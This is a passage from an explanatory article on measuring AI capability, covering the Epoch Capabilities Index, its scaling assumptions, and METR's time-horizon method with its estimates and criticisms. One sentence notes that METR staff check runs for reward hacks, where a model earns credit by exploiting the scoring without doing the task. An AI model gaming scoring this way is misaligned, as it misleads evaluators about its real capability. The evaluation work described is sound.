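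Anthropic builds an internal version of the ECI, the AECI, by adding its own benchmarks to the public data. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, it began publishing the results with Claude Mythos Preview, but only as points on a chart. The inputs cover about 300 models, mostly from the public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Few models have results on both the public and the internal tests, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

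More private benchmarks should make the AECI harder to saturate, but outsiders can't rerun the fit. The AECI's inputs also change between launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, instead of the 25 in earlier launches, and that the scores of older models shifted slightly.

### Why the points are equally spaced

The ECI is meant to be an interval scale. Its equal spacing comes from the formula, as a short derivation shows.

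Suppose someone wants to replace every ability C with a new value f(C), while keeping the formula and all its predictions. A benchmark would need a new difficulty D′ and a new discrimination α′ such that, for every model,

α′(f(C) − D′) = α(C − D).

Solving for f(C) gives (α/α′)C plus a constant, so only affine transformations are possible and the relative sizes of the gaps between models are fixed. This holds only because the modeller requires success to depend on the difference between ability and difficulty, through a curve that has the same shape for every benchmark once shifted and stretched.

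A different formula can make the same predictions with different spacing, as in Michell's rewriting of Rasch's model. If all the discriminations equal 1, writing A for e^C and B for e^D gives

expected score = A / (A + B).

Abilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so two equal steps become steps of 1.7 and 4.7.

### Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strengths

Game players have used both kinds of scale for decades. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and player A beats player B with probability

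strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

A player with twice the strength of another has 2 to 1 odds of beating them. Strength is on a ratio scale, with a true zero for someone who always loses. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant. Doubling a player's strength adds about 120 Elo points, and multiplying it by ten adds 400. Players rated 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400 are equally spaced in Elo, but their strengths are in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100.

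This closely resembles the ECI. Ho and colleagues compare a benchmark's difficulty to the Elo rating of a chess puzzle, where the puzzle is treated as the player's opponent. A model that gets half of a test's questions right has even odds against them, and one that gets a third right has odds of 1 to 2, so the first model is twice as strong in Bradley–Terry terms.

Lewis thinks this works much better for games than for benchmarks, because being good at chess is almost the same thing as winning chess games, while being good at mathematics is different from answering benchmark questions. Twice the odds of a right answer therefore need not mean twice the mathematical ability. Even in chess, winning is an imperfect measure of ability. The best engines essentially never lose to people, which would make their strength relative to a human close to infinite, but few players would call them infinitely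 better.

The effect of an ECI point on the odds of success varies between benchmarks, because they differ in discrimination. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 multiplies the odds by about 5 on a benchmark with discrimination as low as WeirdML's, and by about 67 on one with discrimination as high as ARC-AGI's. Evaluators could in principle select benchmarks with equal discrimination, so that a point always had the same effect on the odds. Lewis grants that this would produce a proper interval scale, but only for success on the selected benchmarks.

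### Other curves and the same data

The evidence is mixed on whether the logistic curve fits better than a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. When Ho and colleagues tried the line instead, it explained 86.8% of the variance in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve. The two did similarly well in cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fit, but the logistic curve did better on the AIC, a measure of fit that penalises complexity.

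The choice between a logistic curve and a straight line affects the spacing between models. Going from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% are equal steps on the logistic curve, but on a straight line the second step is less than a third of the first. The effect on the whole index should be milder, because every model in it has several scores away from the extremes, where the logistic curve is close to a straight line.

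Lewis agrees that changing the link function would mostly alter fine details, such as the gap between two neighbouring releases. To show this, Lewis replaced each model's ECI score with its rank, which discards all information about the distances between scores, and found that the ranks correlated with the scores at about 0.97.

This is limited support for the ECI's spacing, because a correlation that high is compatible with very different accounts of the pace of progress. The numbers from 1 to 10 also correlate at 0.97 with their squares, although the first series grows steadily and the second accelerates. Ranks would be a bad measure of pace in any case, because a developer could raise the top rank by 100 places by splitting one advance into 100 small releases.

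A more serious problem is the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. It implies that, on every test in the index, going from 27% to 50% takes the same increase in ability as going from 88% to 95%. There is no reason to expect an average over many questions to follow such a curve, even if each question does. For example, a benchmark might have half its questions at a difficulty of 0 and half at 10, all with a discrimination of 1. As a model's ability rises from 3 to 7, its expected score goes only from 48% to 52%, because it already gets nearly all the easy questions right and still gets nearly all the hard ones wrong. An index that relied mainly on this benchmark would show almost no progress over those four units of ability.

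The obvious remedy is to let each benchmark have its own rising curve, which psychometricians call Mokken scaling, but this determines only the order of the models. Any monotone transformation of the ability scale gives the same predictions if the curves are adjusted to match. Lewis presents this as a dilemma between strict assumptions, which give equal units of a narrow quantity, and loose assumptions, which suit more kinds of data but give no units. The ECI lies in between because it uses a common curve but lets discriminations vary.

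### Benchmarks that follow the models

Benchmark designers want tests that are hard but not impossible for current models, so the tests change as models improve. Lewis argues that this could distort the index. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became steeper, meaning that small differences in ability produced large differences in score, scores would keep climbing quickly. If the fit underestimated the new benchmarks' steepness, it would show steady progress despite the slowdown.

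Scores from models tested on both old and new benchmarks should reveal such a change, as in the example with models A, B and C. But the comparison depends on the common curve and on having enough overlap. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of models and benchmarks. A test of human ability may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers.

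Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones in the ECI, or about 2 times without regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards a common value. Newer tests may simply be better at separating models. But many of them also focus on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which recent models are trained to do well. Adding these tests may have shifted what the index measures towards those skills, which is one possible explanation for its apparent acceleration in 2024. The discrimination estimates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

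Schools have faced a similar problem when combining tests for different ages into one scale, a procedure called vertical scaling. Depending on the method, the same children can seem to learn faster or slower as they get older, and there is little evidence about which method is right.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* makes a stronger claim about the scale. It says the ECI is linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It also says other quantities need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, for example, METR's time horizon roughly doubled with every 5 points.

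This is partly correct, because under the formula a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark like ARC-AGI by about 8, wherever on the scale it happens. The claim about impressiveness goes beyond the formula, and nobody has an independent measure of impressiveness to test it.

The ECI's simple trends make it convenient, but they don't show that each point represents the same amount of capability. Ho and colleagues left dates and computing power out of the fit, yet the abilities of leading models rose roughly in a straight line over time and with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. This is the best argument for the ECI's spacing, since nobody chose it to make progress look smooth, and scientists often prefer scales that make regularities this simple. On the exponential scale, however, the same regularities would appear as equally smooth curves.

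### One dimension or several

These indexes assume that a single number can describe a model's ability. The main evidence for this is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, so a model's score on a coding test predicts its results on other kinds of test almost as well as on other coding tests.

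Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as expected if a general ability affects them all. The second component, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to tests of using computers and completing office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

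Many scores were missing, and the analysis filled them in from the results of similar models. This probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests also have similar scores on the rest.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the ECI's scale, were at opposite ends of the second component. The size of an ECI point may therefore depend on the mix of benchmarks. Adding tests that favour Claude models would bring Claude 3.5 Sonnet closer to GPT-5 in the underlying fit. The gap between them would still be 20 points by definition, so the gaps between other models would grow in ECI points even if their results had not changed.

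Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominant first component. Models may have a deep common ability, so that improving it makes them better at everything, or they may have separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The second component is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. The difference matters for forecasts because, if the abilities are separate, the index could stop tracking skills that developers no longer work to improve.

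Epoch AI now also publishes indexes for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show a model's strengths on the same scale as the general ECI. A model with a general score of 155 and a maths score of 160 does as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160.

A single scale works much less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but near chance on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and many models show the opposite pattern. If each benchmark has only one difficulty, no choice of values can reproduce both patterns. In August 2026, researchers fitted a version of the index with four abilities per test-taker and included nine human groups, ranging from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and the logistic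 curve converts the weighted sum, minus a difficulty, into an expected score.

The researchers named the four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks a model carries out by itself) and legacy question-answering. The four-axis model predicted scores left out of the fitting far better than a one-axis model did. At that date, the leading models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed average people but not experts. So whether AI was ahead of human experts depended on the axis, and this would not have been visible in a single score.

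Only 6% of the possible scores were available, too few to determine the extra axes, and repeated runs of the fit at first produced different sets of axes. To get one set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis, which moved the forecast dates for AI overtaking those groups by months or years.

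## Task length in human time and how a time horizon is estimated

Time-horizon estimates measure a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it, whereas the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how well AI models do on it. That leaves only the ability of the model to be estimated, and the estimate is in minutes or hours.

### Ngo's proposal and METR's version

In his 2023 essay *Clarifying and Predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed attaching a length of time to the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual work. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do them. A one-month AGI would have to outperform people with 167 working hours for each task. Ngo reasoned that such a system would necessarily beat people at writing large applications, founding startups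 and making scientific discoveries.

Nobody can test a system against most experts on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of METR's paper, narrowed the idea to software and research engineering. METR sets a standard of work and measures how long people take to reach it, whereas Ngo fixed the time people get and compared the quality of the work. A model passes or fails against METR's standard, so nobody has to judge whose work is better.

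### Timing people and running models

METR's tasks come from three collections, which it enlarged in January 2026.

| Collection | Contents | Human time | Tasks in 2025 | Tasks in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | Single steps of software work | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | Varied software tasks | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research engineering | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
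| Total | | | 170 | 228 |

One task, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes people about 3 seconds. Another, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, takes 9 minutes. A third takes 8 hours and involves speeding up a tool for testing financial trades, with a target of 30 times the original speed.

For the 2025 paper, METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts, or baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. The baseliners work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as AI models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

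METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, leaving out failed attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the task's length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 75. Across the suite, ordinary averages would make tasks about 25% longer, according to a note on the METR site by one of the paper's main authors. For 21 of the original tasks, about one in eight, METR had no human timings and used researchers' estimates.

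Each AI model then attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's more recent procedure. The model works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages the sequence of steps. METR converts every result to pass or fail. On RE-Bench, where scores are continuous, a model passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Staff also look for reward hacks, in which a model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

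### Fitting the curve

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to each model's passes and failures. If *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *t* is the time a task takes people, then

log-odds of success = β × log₂(*h* / *t*).

The slope β is the change in the log-odds of success each time the task's length halves or doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. The formula resembles the ECI's but uses the logarithms of two durations in place of ability and difficulty.

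Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is a 77% chance.

| Human time | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
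| 8 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. An 80% chance has log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, and 60 minutes halved 2.31 times is about 12 minutes. The model's 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of its 50% horizon. This is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a slope of 1.2, the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes.

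METR's software finds the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a lone task. METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change older models' horizons, whereas adding one to the ECI can change older models' scores.

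The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not really a second measurement. Two numbers describe the whole curve, so a model that improves only on very long tasks gets a flatter curve, and its 80% horizon can fall. Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. The model in the example would have a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds, but that figure is an extrapolation. Measuring it properly would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, the METR author estimates, and almost none of them could be faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

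### What the hours refer to

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, which indicates how difficult the tasks are. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model runs for two hours or can work alone for that long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in stages.

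The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task of that length can be much higher or lower. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, and examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time evidently leaves out a lot of what makes a task hard for a model.

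METR also counts a task as long only if its parts depend on each other, as when fixing one fault in a complex system reveals the next. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel.

### Measured horizons and their error bars

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. The best fit was a doubling every 207 days, or about seven months. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the growth rate.

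The choice of tasks affected it more. METR (2026) released a second version of the measurement, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only 5 of them, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

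| Model | Original suite, minutes (95% interval) | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Every new estimate in the table falls inside the old interval for the same model, but the trend is steeper because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

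METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval, which shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. The interval does not account for errors in the human times.

All the models are tested on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their horizons together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. A forecaster can also tolerate a fairly large error in the overall level of the horizons, because overstating every horizon by a factor of two makes a predicted milestone only one doubling time earlier.

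The intervals widened as models approached the longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's interval was 5 to 66 hours. Its upper bound is more than twice the length of the longest task because the suite lacked the longer tasks needed to determine where the curve should fall.

In March 2026 METR (2026) examined how much its own choices mattered for this model. One test changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results are at least as good as the real ones on every task, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. In the real data, a few careless failures on those tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. A model can therefore do better on the tests and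 get a lower 50% horizon, which puts even the order of models with similar horizons in doubt.

Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public reduced the horizon even more, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, where the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The drop more likely reflects the estimate's sensitivity to a handful of tasks.

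By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the suite could reliably measure. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported its time horizon as roughly 16 hours, and METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, in November 2026, used new and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month doubling time. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, though *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same update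 in terms of a full working week.

The new figure is lower than the old ones would suggest. At the new pace of improvement, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 68 hours by November. Either the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was too high, which its interval easily allows, or the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same length. Joining the two series into one line would hide this discrepancy.

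The update also included work that people have to judge, a kind of work the 27-hour figure does not cover. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whose hours?

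How long a task takes depends on who does it. METR checked this on a small set of fixes to its own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, mainly because a newcomer has to learn how a project works before changing it. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If the same ratio held for the newest models, a horizon of 27 contractor hours would be 1.5 to 5.4 maintainer hours.

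METR accepts that its task times probably overstate how long an expert would need, and compares its baseliners to new hires or freelancers. This is a reasonable standard, since a model also starts each task without having seen the project. But comparing a horizon with an experienced employee's working day is misleading, because that employee would probably finish the same tasks in less time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's own research tasks by the estimated hours of human work they require. In October 2026, agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 23% and 13% in March. The 50% horizon on this work would be around two to four hours or a little less, far below 27 hours.

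The gap is wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for Google's in-house tasks and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Naam calculates that METR-style projections from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Familiarity with the code can explain much of the gap, but not all if METR's ratio of 5 to 18 is typical. Company tasks are also messier than METR's, and Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. The comparison is rough because it sets projections against results on in-house tasks, and OpenAI's human times are estimates.

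Individual timings are noisy even within METR's chosen group. METR's March analysis found that 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of a task's typical time, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. This noise biases time horizons upward. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose times came out too high, so a model that solves them gets credit for more hours than it should. METR's rough correction would lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although METR stresses that the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

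Counting only successful attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose five people try a task, two finish it in an hour, and three give up after three hours. METR's rule makes it a one-hour task, although most of the five would need more than three hours, if they could do it at all. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. METR could treat each failure as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it, which would lengthen the tasks and raise the models' horizons. It decided against this because people often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

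These failures mean that the baseliners have a time horizon too. Fitting the same kind of curve to human attempts gives a horizon of about 1.5 hours at 50% success, even though human times define the scale. This is possible because an eight-hour task is one that took eight hours for the people who finished it, and many skilled people who start such a task don't finish.

By this standard, o3, at 110 minutes, had already overtaken METR's baseliners in 2025. METR gives the comparison little weight because the baseliners had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Someone who gains little from a sixth hour of debugging may sensibly stop, which then looks like a lack of ability. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the human data are still worth using. It proposes comparing models with people at each task length, instead of requiring models to reach 50% or 80% success even at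 lengths where people increasingly fail. This is fairer in principle, but with the present data a model could outperform people on long tasks because the people had stopped trying. Paying baseliners more would help show how much of the human decline reflects ability.

### Predicting human times from model results

Long tasks are the most expensive to time and the ones METR needs most as models improve. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers a way to avoid much of this cost. It estimates each task's difficulty without human data by fitting the two-parameter logistic model, the same formula as the ECI's, to AI models' results on individual tasks from several benchmarks. On tasks with known human times, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time, so this relationship can be used to predict how long people would need for a task that nobody has timed. Horizons calculated this way double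 about every six months.

The prediction works only if tasks that are equally hard for models take people equally long, which is often not true of tasks from different fields. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, because models had trouble perceiving what was on the screen. A visual task that takes a person one minute can therefore be as hard for a model as a software task that takes 40 to 100 minutes, and a line fitted to software tasks would predict that the visual task takes a person about an hour.

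Even within software, the line may be too simple. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so in that range a small error in a task's difficulty becomes a large error in its predicted time. BRIDGE can estimate missing times for tasks similar to those people have already timed, but its doubling time is not an independent check on METR's, because both rely on the same kind of human timings.

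## What a longer time horizon shows about capability

When a model's time horizon doubles, the model has moved up to tasks that take people twice as long. How much more capable it has become depends on the conversion function, the curve that relates human time to difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. In October 2026 the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested that assumption on METR's data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

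### Converting ability into minutes

Nguyen and Fithian break the estimation of a time horizon into three steps:

1. Estimate a difficulty for every task and an ability for every model from the pattern of passes and failures, as in Rasch's model. Human times play no part yet.
2. Fit a curve that predicts a task's difficulty from its human time. This curve is the conversion function.
3. For each model, find the difficulty at which it has a 50% chance of success, and use the curve to convert that difficulty back into human time.

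METR's method does all of this in one calculation and assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend, provided difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. Their curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI.

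A model whose horizon lies in the flat stretch can therefore gain many minutes from a small improvement. If difficulty rose by 0.2 units between 3 and 30 minutes and by 1 unit between 30 minutes and 5 hours, the second increase would take five times as much added ability, even though both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. These figures are invented, but they show why Nguyen and Fithian consider the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier. Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes falls in this stretch.

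The bent curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit more accurately, on average, than the straight line did on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The two curves gave nearly the same predictions for the strongest models, so the correction matters more for the chart's earlier points than for its latest ones.

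Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests for any metric of this kind. The first, predictiveness, is how well human time predicts difficulty. If it predicts well, a model with a much longer horizon should succeed much more often on tasks of intermediate length. METR's suite passes this test overall but does poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, where a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length. The second, comparability, is whether the same multiple of human time means the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. METR's suite fails this test because difficulty rises little with human time between 2 and 30 minutes. Neither test checks whether the tasks represent real work, whether one number per model is enough, or whether the human times are sound.

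The abilities from the first step have no unit. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled them with one multiplier and one added constant, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the logarithms of METR's horizons. The match was almost perfect (R² = 0.996), and closer than the match between METR's horizons and Nguyen and Fithian's own. A model's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, from a few seconds to 30 hours, so a bend in the middle of the curve hardly changes it, although the bend does change how many minutes a given ability corresponds to. METR's published horizon is therefore close to an ability score relabeled in minutes, though the match would not have held if the conversion function had been more curved.

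This makes the logarithmic version of METR's chart about as good an interval scale as Rasch's model can provide. It doesn't show that equal steps on the chart are equal amounts of capability, because the logistic curve sets the spacing of Rasch abilities, and Michell's exponential rewriting would fit the same passes and failures equally well.

Nobody knows the shape of the conversion function beyond 30 hours, where METR's data ended, and it could flatten again or steepen. In a January 2026 note for METR on the paper's limitations, Thomas Kwa, one of its main authors, mentions a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. If an AI can do everything that people can do, no task is long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%. An AI that reached an infinite time horizon with finite ability would need less and less added ability for each further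 doubling of the horizon, so the conversion function would have to level off. Forecasts depend heavily on how soon that happens. Kwa reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing this one assumption can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Hours or the logarithm of hours

Lewis argues that the logarithm of human time is probably closer to capability than time itself, because the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty. As a rough formula,

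time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability).

Each extra unit of difficulty makes a task take ten times as long, and a person who is 0.3 units less able takes about twice as long on every task. An adult may take one second to recall the answer to a multiplication problem that a child needs a minute to work out, but few people would call the adult sixty times better at maths. Psychologists find roughly this multiplicative pattern in test-takers, whose completion times differ by factors rather than by fixed numbers of minutes. METR's contractors also fit the pattern, taking 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make the same fixes.

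If the formula is right, steady growth in a model's ability would appear as exponential growth in its time horizon. The exponential would come from how much longer people take as tasks get harder, so we could learn little from it about the pace of AI.

Lewis also points out that if the horizon itself is treated as capability, a single version update counts as a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. In the data Lewis used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had 719, an increase of 426 minutes. The estimate for the newer model is very uncertain, but better data would not remove the oddity, because on a linear scale any step that more than doubles the horizon is larger than all the progress before it. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, about a tenth of the 13 doublings between GPT-2's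 2 seconds and Claude Opus 4.5.

Lewis also observes that the share of METR's tasks a model completes rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of its horizon, by about 6 percentage points per doubling. This supports the logarithm less than it seems to, because METR's choice of task lengths would produce roughly the same line. The tasks run from 1 second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would add about 6% of them.

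A good reply to the whole argument is that employers pay for labour by the hour. At $75 an hour, a one-hour task costs $75 and a ten-hour task costs $750. A model that progresses from the first task to the second saves ten times as much human work each time it succeeds, whether we call it ten times as able or one unit better. Multiples of time therefore matter in their own right for questions about labour.

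The reply supports using hours to measure the work saved by each success, but the total saving may grow more slowly than the horizon. Kwa warns in a note for METR that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if a model needs human help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Some work is worth delegating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. To estimate a speedup from a horizon, researchers would also have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them.

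### Horizons for other kinds of work

A conversion function fitted to software tasks may not hold for other kinds of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (Kwa and Vincent Cheng, July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Many of these had only an overall score available, which isn't enough to fit both a horizon and a slope, so Kwa and Cheng assumed the average slope from METR's own suite, about 0.6 per doubling of task length, and found the horizon that would produce the published score.

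| Kind of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, competition maths | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate, about two years behind |
| Tesla's self-driving | Separate method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

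A time horizon should therefore be stated for a particular domain. The same generation of models could do software tasks that take people an hour or more, but computer-use tasks of only a minute or two. One reason may be that the models are clumsy with the mouse. OSWorld, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to this problem. The growth rates are more alike, and Kwa and Cheng found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential. Their evidence is noisy, though, because many of the human times are estimates. For competition maths, they started from the time a contestant should spend on each question and assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest.

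Kwa and Cheng also required task length to predict failure sufficiently well. If doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models (a slope below 0.25), they considered the horizon meaningless and left the benchmark out of the main analysis.

Video benchmarks failed this test when Kwa and Cheng used video length as the measure of task length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the decline continued at that rate, its success would drop below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. Irrelevant footage might have explained the slow decline, so they ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the segments needed for each answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could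 have been zero. They suspect that a longer video doesn't add steps to the reasoning. A person can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor guide to how long a person needs to answer.

Price was no better a predictor on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. How much a client paid for a job had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. This result is more puzzling because the price should roughly follow the engineer's hours. Kwa wrote six months later that he still didn't know the reason.

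*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered a far wider range of work. It used 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, all of which involve text and seemed likely to go at least 10% faster with a language model's help. Forty-one models wrote answers to realistic examples of these tasks. People with experience of the work reported how long each task takes and gave the answers more than 60,000 scores from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

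Task length affected success much less than in METR's suite. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when the researchers ran the same calculation on METR's data. A 60% chance of success would fall to 53% with the smaller drop and to 34% with the larger one.

On so flat a curve, the time horizon depends almost entirely on the success rate one picks. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their models together gives these horizons:

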